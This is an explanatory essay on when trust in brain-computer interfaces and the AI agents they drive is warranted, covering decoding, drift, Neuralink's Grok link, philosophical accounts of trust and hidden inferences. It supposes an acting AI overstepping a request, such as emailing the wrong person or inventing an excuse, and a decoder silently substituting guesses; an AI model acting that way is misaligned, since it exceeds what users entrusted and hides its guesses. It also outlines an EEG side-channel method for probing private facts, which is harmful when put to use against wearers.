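# Trusting an AI That Reads and Acts on Brain Signals

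## How an AI reads and acts on brain signals

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, speech, movement or commands. Researchers developed BCIs mainly for people who can no longer move or speak but whose thinking is largely intact, for example because of a spinal cord injury, a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Early BCIs let a user move a cursor or pick out letters one at a time. Newer ones use AI models to produce whole sentences, help steer a robotic arm, or hand a task to a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step jobs on a computer by itself. Brain-coupled AI is any AI system that takes a person's brain signals as input and acts on what it infers from them. The user sees the resulting sentence or movement but usually can't see how the AI inferred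 it.

### From sensor to action

*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2026) describes speech brain-computer interfaces as a stack of layers with a loop running back through the user. The review was written mostly at the company Tether Evo.

Suppose a woman with ALS tries to say "water". Her muscles do not respond, but neurons in the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx still fire in patterns that match the movements she is attempting. Electrodes record the voltages, and software reduces them to features, a few numbers per electrode that carry most of the useful information. For electrodes inside the cortex, a common feature is the count of threshold crossings, the times the voltage passes a set level. Each crossing is a sign that a nearby neuron has fired. For electrodes on the brain's surface, the feature is usually the strength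 of the signal between 70 and 150 hertz, the "high-gamma" band, which follows the firing of the local population of cells.

The features go to the decoder, the model that maps recorded neural activity to an estimate of what the user intends or experiences. It estimates p(y | x), the probability of an output sequence y given a recording x. In speech systems, y is often a string of phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. Training such a decoder is hard because nobody can observe when a silent speaker began each sound. One widely used training method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of every possible way of lining up the sounds with the recording, so engineers need to know only which sentence the user attempted.

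To turn likely phonemes into words, most speech systems add a language prior, which is a language model's estimate of which words are likely, and combine it with the neural evidence to choose the output. The counterpart in devices that move things is shared autonomy, in which the user's decoded commands and an AI's own commands jointly control the device. For example, the user might bring a robotic hand near a cup while the AI shapes the grip. Finally, the system acts by displaying "water" on a screen or speaking it in a synthetic voice. The user's reaction to seeing or hearing the result shapes the brain activity that the system records next.

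### What each recording method can pick up

Everything downstream depends on what the sensors register, and no method registers everything. The comparison below draws mainly on Khajehnejad and colleagues.

| Method | Where the sensors sit | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Fast changes in the combined activity of large areas | Fine location; muscle activity and electrical interference contaminate the signal |
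| Functional MRI (fMRI) | In a scanner around the head | Blood-flow changes across the whole brain | Anything quick, since blood flow lags neural activity |
| Endovascular electrodes | Inside a blood vessel near the cortex | Activity near the vessel, without open-brain surgery | Fine location; the signal is weaker than that of other implants |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | On the surface of the brain | Population activity, to the millisecond, over a broad area | Single neurons, and most of the cortex folded into grooves |
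| Depth electrodes (sEEG) | On thin leads pushed into the brain | Deep and folded regions that surface grids cannot reach | Most of the tissue between a few sparse leads |
| Intracortical arrays | In the cortex itself | The firing of individual neurons and small groups | Everything outside a small patch |

The intracortical devices give the most detail. A classic Utah array has up to 96 silicon electrodes, while Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Intracortical devices also require the most surgery, and their signals can deteriorate over months or years as tissue reacts, the electrodes shift slightly or individual contacts fail.

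Researchers dispute whether anyone has decoded open-ended text from EEG, which records from the scalp, because some of the apparent success may come from the language model's guesses, memorised material or quirks in the datasets. Decoding from fMRI has firmer support, but it mostly recovers the gist of a passage that the person heard or read, and it needs long recordings and relies heavily on a language model. An implant in the motor cortex, by contrast, can track an attempted tongue movement from moment to moment, but it doesn't record directly from the regions that carry most of a sentence's meaning.

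### Calibration, drift and co-adaptation

Before a decoder works, it needs recordings of brain signals paired with known intentions. Engineers collect these in calibration sessions, where the user attempts prompted movements or sentences. In his sessions, Kenneth Shock, a Neuralink trial participant with ALS, spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them, then only imagined them, according to Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*.

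The simplest decoder is a weighted sum, ŷ = Wx + b, where x is the list of features, ŷ is the estimated intention, and the weights W and offset b come from the calibration data. Engineers choose the weights that minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖W‖², where y is what the user was attempting. The first term is the squared error of the estimates. The second penalises large weights to keep the decoder from fitting noise in a short session, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Linear decoders still do well at cursor and reaching tasks. Speech decoders are usually neural networks, but they are fitted on the same principle.

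A hypothetical example with two electrodes shows how a rule for moving a cursor can become inaccurate over time. Electrode A records 20 spikes a second when the user is at rest and 30 when they try to move the cursor right. Electrode B records 20 at rest and 10 during the same attempt. The rule "speed = 0.5 × (A − B)" therefore gives a rightward speed of 10 during the attempt and 0 at rest. Some weeks later, tissue has grown around electrode A, which now registers only half the spikes. The same attempt now gives 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5, a quarter of the intended speed. At rest, the rule gives 0.5 × (10 − 20) = −5, so the cursor moves left even though the user isn't trying to move it.

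Drift is change over time in neural signals or recordings that makes a fixed decoder less accurate. Tissue growth is one cause, but learning, the user's mental state and the task also alter the recording. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that the neural patterns behind a behaviour can shift substantially while the behaviour looks stable.

Users adjust too. In the invented case, the user may discover that a slight push to the right holds the cursor still, because A fires 24 spikes a second but the electrode registers only 12, which matches the 12 at B. If engineers then recalibrate to correct for A's missing half, the two corrections together overshoot, though each was reasonable when it was made. The same push now moves the cursor right at a speed of 0.5 × (24 − 12) = 6, until the user unlearns it.

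Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation, and it often helps. In experiments where users could see the decoder's output, they changed their neural strategies in ways that improved its performance over time. *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Neuralink deliberately encourages co-adaptation with a live display of signal strength and distribution. The participant tries different ways of mentally pronouncing words and watches which give a stronger signal. But because of co-adaptation, a decoder's score on stored recordings is a weak guide to how it will behave when someone is using it. Delayed or altered feedback can change the user's neural activity even when the task stays the same.

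### Commands, states and stimulation

The examples so far involve deliberate attempts to speak or move. Other systems monitor states, such as sleep stage, stress, attention or mental workload, and the wearer need do nothing for them to work. They rely on implicit signals, meaning brain activity that the user did not produce as a command; a reaction to an error is one example. Consumer EEG headsets sold for wellness belong here. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, judge that these headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, which muscle movement or outside noise easily disrupts. (Meta's wristband, which often comes up in the same discussions, reads muscle signals at the forearm and does not record the brain.)

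One recording can contain both deliberate commands and implicit signals. Continuous speech decoders often work on a window of brain activity that includes the preparation before an attempt to speak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine a robotic arm that moves more fluently because its decoder uses subconscious preparatory signals alongside conscious intentions. Users of such an arm would send both through the same electrodes and would be unable to feel the difference.

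Most of the communication implants described here only read brain signals, and they influence the brain only through what the user perceives. Some devices also stimulate the brain. Two sleep products, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, monitor the wearer's EEG in real time and play sounds intended to alter brain activity. Medical implants can do this with electric current. If a device that only reads misjudges a word, the user can see the word and reject it. But if a sleep band misjudges a sleep stage, it plays the wrong sound to someone who can't notice the error, and the sound may alter the brain activity the band uses for its next estimate.

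### Brain foundation models

Engineers have traditionally trained each decoder for one task on one dataset, often from one person. Developers instead pretrain a brain foundation model on recordings from many people, then adapt it to particular tasks. Pretraining usually needs no labels. Developers repeatedly hide part of a recording, have the model predict it from the rest, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns that hold across people and equipment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe BrainLM, trained on 6,700 hours of fMRI, and BrainWave, trained on more than 40,000 hours of EEG and recordings from inside the skull.

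Pretraining widens the range of facts that can be inferred from brain signals. A pretrained model turns any new recording into a general-purpose numerical summary, and a small add-on model can be enough to extract a particular fact from it. A decoder trained only to move a cursor outputs only cursor movements, so inferring anything else from the same signals would first require a large labelled dataset. With a pretrained model, a few labelled examples may be enough, and they can come from people other than the user. The developers of NeuroLM, which converts EEG into units that a language model can process, adapted one system to six tasks, including detecting abnormal recordings, recognising emotions, staging sleep and estimating mental workload. BrainLM's developers used their model to predict age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder from brain scans. A company that stores raw signals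 could later run classifiers on them that did not exist when the user agreed to the recording.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to implants. BrainLM uses whole-brain scans, while an implant with a thousand electrodes in one patch of motor cortex records a much narrower range of activity, so success at predicting anxiety from the scans does not show that anyone could predict it from the implant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also stress that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts. A decoder that reconstructs meaning, trained on hours of a cooperative person's fMRI data, produces a paraphrase at best. Still, the implant maker Synchron, whose Stentrode records from inside a blood vessel, announced a brain foundation model called Chiral in March 2025.

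### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Neuralink's implants are still in clinical trials. The company's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of his arms and legs in a 2016 accident. Vance writes in *The Merge* that in January 2024 a robot sewed electrode threads into Arbaugh's motor cortex so that he could browse, text and play games by thinking about where the cursor should go. The second participant, Alex, became the first to operate a robotic arm with the system, according to Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*. The registry entry for Neuralink's speech trial, *VOICE*, describes an early feasibility study with six participants. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, in his daily life at home for two years, as Constantin reported in *UC Davis brain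 implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026).

In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink connected its speech decoder to an AI agent. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) reported that the company was letting disabled people use their thoughts to make phone calls and control Grok, an AI assistant from another of Musk's companies. Neuralink had published the demonstration video on October 29. As Antipov describes it, the participant mentally says "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, the software turns the brain activity into a command, and the Grok agent carries out the task on the computer by itself. In the demonstration, Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), which identifies the participant as Kenneth, the company's twenty-first implant recipient. Neuralink treats the feature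 as an experimental prototype. Its engineers built and tested most of the new functions in a 72-hour session at the participant's home.

In September, Neuralink showed Shock telling his partner "I love you". He started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026). By the end of October, the software could detect when he was trying to speak and when he was silent, which spares a paralysed person the effort of starting and stopping it.

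A user who moves a cursor through a task has to give dozens or hundreds of small commands, as 凤凰网 points out, and watch throughout. That is tiring, but each step gives them a chance to notice a mistake. An agent needs only one sentence to do the same task, so more depends on decoding that sentence correctly. Neuralink says that one participant in the speech trial reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8% in the first week. If that rate applied to each word independently, a ten-word request would come through without a mistake about 55% of the time (0.942¹⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, and many would be harmless to an agent that can work out a garbled request from its context, so the share of requests that go wrong in practice could be well below the remaining 45%. We can't tell how far below from a single week's figure.

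## What trust is, and when it is warranted

Someone who sends a request to an agent through a brain implant can't know beforehand whether the request will go wrong. They can reread every sentence and watch every step, which takes much of the effort the agent was supposed to save, or they can let the agent run. Letting it run often takes trust, though people also do it out of habit or because they have no alternative.

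### Trust, reliance, confidence and acceptance

The definition of trust that psychologists use most comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on an expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The part about monitoring matters most for a brain-computer interface, because its user sees the output but not the inference behind it.

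Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance, which is a behavior. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

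People also rely on things they don't trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of shoppers who have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. A person with ALS who has no other quick way to speak may likewise depend all day on a decoder they distrust.

Mayer and colleagues take a distinction between confidence and trust from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People are confident when they expect things to go well without considering the alternatives, as most do when they leave the house unarmed. Trust begins when they recognise a risk and choose to take it. In a decoder, "confidence" instead means the probability it assigns to its own output. Acceptance is agreeing to have or use a system, for whatever reason. A patient may accept an implant because nothing else has worked.

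These attitudes and actions do not always match. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. The hours someone spends using a BCI are therefore weak evidence that they trust it.

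### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues argue that trust depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on three qualities the truster perceives in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to handle an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Few customers would see integrity in a company that consistently pursued profit at any cost, because they would not accept that principle.

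One party can have some of these qualities and lack others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who is highly able and known for honesty but has no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might hesitate to admit a mistake, because the mentor could use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. Similarly, a BCI company could build an excellent decoder, describe its data practices truthfully and still use what it learned against the interests of the person with the implant.

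Predictability alone does not warrant trust. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news knows what to expect, and keeps quiet for that reason. Similarly, a headset that sent every reading to its wearer's employer would be predictable, but that would not make it trustworthy.

Lee and See match ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose in machines. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended, so the benevolence that matters is the designers' rather than the machine's. Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance, so a user has reason to ask what a BCI is for even when it works well.

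### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fears or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied only on his routine.

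Trust also involves discretion. In Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has to judge how best to look after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because the parents entrusted her only with the child. A friend who hears a confidence and then tries to solve the problem unasked may overstep in the same way. A trusted person must therefore mean well and also stay within the limits of what was entrusted to them, which is a demanding standard for any system that finishes people's sentences.

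### Trust that a contract will hold

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in AI in terms of a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit commitment about how a system will behave. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. Trust requires that the person see some risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

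Jacovi and colleagues insist on naming the contract, because a system can fulfill one contract and not another. Even "being accurate" can cover several contracts. Suppose a decoder gets every sentence right except those containing a person's name, which make up half of a user's sentences. A user who knows only that the decoder is right half the time can't trust it with any particular sentence. Once they learn that the errors are all in sentences with names, they can trust it with the rest.

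Trust is warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that it would change if the trustworthiness changed. Jacovi and colleagues contrast trust that comes from a model's performance with trust that comes from a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so someone who judges by the interface may often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, that person would still trust the model.

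People can also withhold trust that a system deserves. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) calls this unwarranted distrust. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

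Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring a person's trust, changing the system's actual trustworthiness, and measuring the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. For example, a woman's speech decoder might get 95 in 100 sentences right, and she might let 90 in 100 go out without rereading them. Rereading is a sensible measure if we accept the "anti-monitoring" view of trust that Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe for medical AI, which ties trust to the need to monitor a system during use. With her prior consent, engineers lower the decoder's accuracy to 80 in 100 without telling her which day they will do it. If she soon lets only 60 in 100 go out unchecked, her trust depended on the accuracy. If she still lets 88 go out, most of her trust depends on something else, perhaps how lifelike the synthetic voice sounds.

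A large change in trust does not prove that her trust was at the right level. Everett and colleagues note that people's trust drops quickly when they see an algorithm make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. A user who gave up a good decoder over one silly error would also show a large change. Trust is calibrated when how far a person relies on a system matches how reliable it is in that situation. Users can adjust their trust to a change in the system only if they see the change or someone tells them about it.

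### Whether anyone can trust an AI

By Baier's standard, a decoder looks more like Kant's routine than like Kant. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust an AI at all. Their reasoning, which Everett and colleagues summarise, can be set out in four steps:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to depend on their good will or on their sense of responsibility for a commitment.
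2. Good will and a sense of responsibility require a mind with motives and an understanding of obligations.
3. AI systems do not have such minds.
4. Therefore people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Evidence about how people feel and talk does not help them do that. Participants in one study that Everett and colleagues cite found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* (Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant correlation between how far 90 young men said they trusted other people and how far they said they trusted AI products. That hints at two different attitudes, though the sample was small and narrow. But people can feel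 trust towards something incapable of good will, and some philosophers think this is why talk of trusting AI is dangerous.

Accounts of trust based on commitment challenge the first premise. Jacovi and colleagues borrow from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant the idea that to trust someone is to believe they will keep a commitment. With AI, the developer can make the commitment. For example, a company might promise that its decoder will output only what the user tried to say. Whether it keeps that promise depends on how the decoder behaves.

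The problem with this reply is that it also applies to a chair. A furniture maker commits to a chair that will hold a person's weight, but few people would say they trust the chair. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance by whether the user attributes intent to the machine. On their definition, trust in AI depends partly on a mistake, because someone who fully understood that a decoder intends nothing would only rely on it.

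Another reply accepts the argument but looks for trust in the people behind a BCI. Engineers, clinicians, company directors and regulators can have good will, make promises and answer for breaking them. Lee and See note that people already trust engineers they know nothing about, because of the profession's education and regulation. Jacovi and colleagues class trust in a developer as trust between people. They hold that their definition of warrant does not apply to it, since chance and outside events make it hard to say when a person has been trustworthy.

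The second reply is more convincing for a BCI because it identifies who can betray the user. A user has reason to be disappointed when a decoder garbles a sentence, and reason to feel betrayed by the company if it knew that the decoder garbled such sentences and kept quiet. People can still speak of trusting the software, meaning that they expect it to keep a contract, as long as they don't suppose that it cares about them. The causal question of whether users would trust a company less if its conduct got worse also seems worth asking, despite the reservations of Jacovi and colleagues.

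### The recording, the decoder, the acting AI and the maker

Asking a user whether they trust their BCI combines several questions. Lee and See say trust has "functional specificity" when it follows the capabilities of particular components and not just those of the whole system. Suppose a user tries to say "Tell Anna I can't come on Friday", and an agent is supposed to email her.

| What the user trusts | With what | How it might fail | What the user would notice |
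|---|---|---|---|
| The recording | Picking up the attempt to speak | A failing electrode distorts the signal | A wrong sentence |
| The decoder | Finding the words the user meant | It outputs "can" instead of "can't" | A wrong sentence |
| The acting AI | Doing what the user asked and no more | It emails a different Anna, or invents an excuse | Perhaps nothing until someone replies |
| The maker | Using the recording only for agreed purposes | It keeps the recording and estimates the user's mood from it | Nothing |

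A user who sees a wrong sentence can't tell whether the electrode or the decoder is at fault, and may lose trust in a decoder that only needs a better signal. Misconduct by the maker produces no visible error, so users are likely to judge the maker by how well the electrode and decoder work, which is poor evidence of its conduct. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of BCI privacy policies which found that most manufacturers offer no technical guarantee that their own staff cannot access the neural data. However accurate the decoder is, users of those devices have to rely on the staff not to look at their data.

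### A pacemaker, an interpreter and a secret profile

A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity and delivers a pulse when a beat is late. The wearer's life may depend on it, and they can't check it from moment to moment. Few wearers think it has intentions, so they rely on the pacemaker and trust the cardiologist and the manufacturer, as both Baier and Jacovi et al. use those words. Both the reliance and the trust can be warranted even if the wearer doesn't understand the electronics. Clinics test pacemakers at intervals, so if the battery began to fail, someone competent would probably find out and tell the wearer. The contract is also narrow, because the device only has to stop the heart from beating too slowly, which requires no information about what the wearer means or wants.

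An interpreter is trusted to do much more. Suppose a man who cannot speak spells out words by looking at letters on a board, while a woman who knows him well reads them aloud and finishes his sentences to spare him effort. One afternoon he spells "no vis" and she tells the nurse, "No visitors today, he's tired." She is skilled and means well, but he didn't mention being tired, and he may have been angry with the visitor. Like a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery, she has taken charge of something he did not entrust to her. He can frown, though, and the nurse can ask which words were his. The interpreter can admit that she guessed, and if she keeps doing it he can find someone else. A decoder with a language prior also completes what the user began, but nobody can tell which words were guesses unless engineers have built in a way to show it.

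Suppose a BCI gets 98 sentences in 100 right, while its maker secretly runs the recordings through a mood classifier and sells the results to an insurer. Each result is an undisclosed inference, a conclusion about the user that someone draws from neural data and does not show them. If we judged trust only by reliance on the output, we would find little wrong here, because the sentences are nearly always correct. In terms of contracts, the user's trust that the system will get their words right may be fully warranted, but their trust that it will protect their privacy is not. Stopping the profiling would change neither what the user sees on the screen nor how much they trust the maker.

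A user whose only evidence is an accurate decoder would trust an honest maker and a dishonest one equally, so their trust is unwarranted even if the maker is honest and will never betray it. An independent auditor with access to the company's servers could make that trust warranted, provided the auditor would detect any profiling and tell the users.

Under Baier's moral test, a trust relationship is decent only if it could survive each party learning what the other depends on to keep it going. The maker in this example depends on the user's ignorance, and most users would leave if they found out. Baier allows for some ignorance, since citizens can trust intelligence officers to protect the country while knowing that the officers keep secrets from them. A BCI company could similarly keep its decoder's design confidential and pass the test, as long as its users knew about the secrecy and had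 no reason to object.

### Conditions for warrant

These cases suggest six conditions for warranted trust in a brain-coupled AI. If a system meets only some of them, the user has reason to trust it with some things but not others.

- Competence: the recording, the decoder and the acting AI work well enough for the task and for what is at stake in it.
- Respect for intention: the system acts on what the user meant as a command, and does not put a stray brain signal or a plausible guess in its place.
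- Candour about uncertainty: when the evidence is weak, the system makes that plain or asks before it acts.
- Checkability: the user, or someone acting for them, can find out whether the system and its maker are keeping their commitments. Otherwise a failure on any of the other conditions might leave the user's trust unchanged.
- Loyalty: the people who control the system and its data use them for the user's benefit. In some relationships the law demands this as a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for another's benefit.
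- Continuity: the other conditions go on being true as neural signals drift, software updates arrive and companies change owners or close.

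## Why users cannot check what the system infers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that BCI users often can't check what a system has inferred from their brain signals. They call this gap between what the system can infer and what the user can check "verification asymmetry."

### The argument and its premises

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI interprets brain activity with probabilistic models, so it may be wrong, and users have no direct way to confirm that it understood them.
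2. It can act within milliseconds, before the user could consciously review the action or take it back.
3. The recording includes involuntary signals, such as fleeting emotional reactions, which users do not choose to send and may not notice.
4. Repeated use may change the brain, and with it the person who is supposed to do the checking.
5. Therefore a system could misread its users, or steer them, without their being able to tell.

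Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as a reason to impose fiduciary duties on such systems, but some of their premises are stronger than others.

Checking what a decoder infers becomes difficult when the result is hidden or the user has nothing to compare it with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example: as electrodes wear out, a foundation model is likely to fill in the lost signals to keep performance up. The sentences could then stay fluent while less and less of them came from the user's brain. Decoders are also probabilistic. A keyboard key gives the same letter every time, but the same attempt at a word may come out differently from one day to the next, so users have to expect errors and can't learn in advance where they will fall. This alone doesn't prevent checking, since phone dictation is probabilistic too and people correct it by reading the text.

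A robotic arm or a brain stimulator makes small adjustments too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Speed is less of a problem for text, because designers can have the system hold a sentence on the screen until the user confirms it. If a message goes out too fast to stop, that is usually a design choice.

Animal research gives some support to the premise about brain change. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* describes two rhesus monkeys that learned to move a cursor through a virtual 3D space using brain signals. Each monkey saw a target, waited while it was hidden, and then moved the cursor to where the target had been. During the wait, the researchers recorded the monkey planning the movement before it saw any result. The planning signals changed along with the commands the monkeys were learning to give. But brains change whenever someone learns to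 use a tool, so this is not evidence that a BCI can alter what its user wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise that only as a possibility, suggesting that long-term use might make people more dependent on a system or more open to its influence. Users would find such a change hard to notice, because they would be judging the system by preferences it had helped to form.

Involuntary signals are a problem only if a system uses them. Researchers have built systems that do, and one experiment tested whether people could steer a cursor without knowing they were doing so.

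### A cursor steered by unnoticed reactions

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) recorded EEG from 19 people through 64 scalp electrodes while they watched a cursor move around a grid with one corner marked as the target. About every three seconds, the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point, in any of up to eight directions. Participants pressed one key if they judged the jump acceptable for reaching the target and another if they did not. The computer logged these key presses but did not use them to control the cursor.

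The cursor moved at random on a four-by-four grid of points for the first 600 jumps. The researchers used these recordings to train a separate classifier for each participant to distinguish reactions to jumps straight towards the target from reactions to jumps at least 135 degrees off course. For every jump, the software averaged the voltage at each of 64 electrodes over eight windows of 50 milliseconds, starting 50 milliseconds after the jump. The classifier combined the resulting 512 numbers in a weighted sum to classify the brain's reaction as a response to a correct or an incorrect move. The useful signal came mostly from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, and its strength varied with how far the jump deviated from the right direction.

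Sixteen of the participants continued to a second stage, in which the classifier's output influenced the cursor. If the classifier labeled a jump correct, the software made the cursor more likely to go that way again, and if it labeled a jump incorrect, less likely. The researchers compared the number of jumps needed to reach the target with the numbers for a cursor that moved at random and a simulated cursor that received perfect feedback.

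| Grid | Random cursor | Cursor steered by brain reactions | Perfect feedback | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 jumps | 13 jumps | 10 jumps | (27 − 13) / (27 − 10) = 82% |
| 6 × 6 | 90 jumps | 23 jumps | 14 jumps | (90 − 23) / (90 − 14) = 88% |

The figures are medians. The classifier did well on the larger grid even though it had no training data from that grid. On the small grid, seven participants each had one run in which the cursor failed to reach the target within the limit.

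The participants had consented to the experiment and knew that the researchers were recording their brain activity, but they did not know that they had any influence on the cursor. They watched every jump and had seconds to think about each one. The extra time that a slower system allows therefore does not protect someone who doesn't know there is anything to check.

The experiment also illustrates how weak evidence adds up. Suppose a classifier reads a single reaction correctly 70% of the time, which is too unreliable to act on for most purposes. If it goes with the majority of its readings from nine reactions to the same kind of event, it will be right about 90% of the time, provided the errors are independent. A system that runs all day can collect far more than nine reactions.

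The participants paid close attention and made a conscious, deliberate judgement of each jump. Only the use of their reactions was hidden from them. The software could always match each reaction to the jump that prompted it. The goal it inferred was a corner marked on the screen, which is far from a private wish, so it would be a mistake to describe this as mind-reading.

Each jump prompted a response from the participant's brain, and Zander and colleagues saw that a more advanced system could choose its prompts to get the information it lacked. They imagine an electronic book that changes its plot according to the reader's feelings, without the reader needing to know that the system exists. They warn that designers could give such a system an agenda that conflicts with the user's intentions, and that relying on automatic responses endangers informed consent. They write that users should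 always have access to full information about what the system is doing and why.

### What a user can and cannot see

Someone who speaks through an implant might reply that this has little to do with them, because they can read each sentence they try to say and know if it is wrong. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man, called T15, who sees his decoded words in a corner of the screen before he copies them into an email or another program. He does this with a cursor that he also controls through the implant and has used for an average of two hours a day.

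In ordinary conversation, the user is best placed to catch a wrong sentence, because nobody else knows what they meant to say. An engineer reading "See you on Thursday" can't tell that it should have been Tuesday. Users will miss some errors. If a decoder gets 50 sentences in 1,000 wrong and the user spots 45, five wrong messages still go out. The user also can't see which words the language model guessed. But when the output is visible, the asymmetry between system and user is weak, and better displays and easier corrections can weaken it further.

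Inferences are even harder for users to check when a system acts on implicit signals. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an earlier study in which people drove a real car while doing a second task, which stood in for dealing with the car's electronic warnings and information. When the system detected high mental workload, it interrupted the second task. A commercial version might hold back messages from a busy driver. If it wrongly classified the driver as overloaded and held back a message about low fuel, the driver would have no reason to think there had been one.

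Telling people about such a system helps them check it, because they can still see its effects. A driver who knows how it works may notice that messages stop on an empty road and conclude that something is wrong. Zander's participants could have looked for a link between the jumps they approved of and where the cursor went next. But they would still have had to guess from the system's behaviour what it had inferred.

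When the system makes an undisclosed inference, such as a mood profile that the maker secretly sells to an insurer, nothing on the screen reveals it to the user. The user may feel the consequences much later, perhaps as a higher premium, with no way to trace them back. The asymmetry is strongest in these cases, and a fast, accurate, well-designed speech decoder does not reduce it.

### Private facts from a consumer headset

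In 2012, computer scientists showed that people could give away information in this way through consumer EEG headsets. Companies were already selling these headsets for a few hundred dollars and running app stores for them. An outside developer's app could read the raw signal and control what appeared on the screen. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies et al., 2012) examined whether a dishonest developer could use that access to learn things the wearer would not willingly share.

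Their method relied on a well-known peak in the EEG that tends to appear about 300 milliseconds after people see something that stands out as meaningful to them. To try to learn such things as a student's month of birth, bank, or neighbourhood, the researchers showed students a series of images and had software look for the ones that produced the strongest response. Compared with random guessing, the software reduced the uncertainty about the answer by roughly 15% to 40% on average.

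Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 15% cut leaves about 2.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely answers, and a 40% cut leaves about 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four. The headset helped the researchers narrow down the answer, but the software's first guess would still often have been wrong.

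The conditions were also favourable. Martinovic and colleagues had usable data from 28 computer science students, who sat still, followed instructions and knew that the experiment concerned privacy. The software tried to guess a PIN that the students had memorised for the occasion. One version of the bank test failed completely because the students recognised every bank's logo. The response indicates that an image means something to a person, but working out what it means takes further guesswork. *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) returned to the PIN experiment and confirmed that partial recovery was possible.

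A person wearing such a headset would see the pictures but not what the software infers from their brain signals. An app could also hide the pictures in a game as part of the scenery. The software would still need a record of what the wearer was looking at, but a developer who controls the screen always has one.

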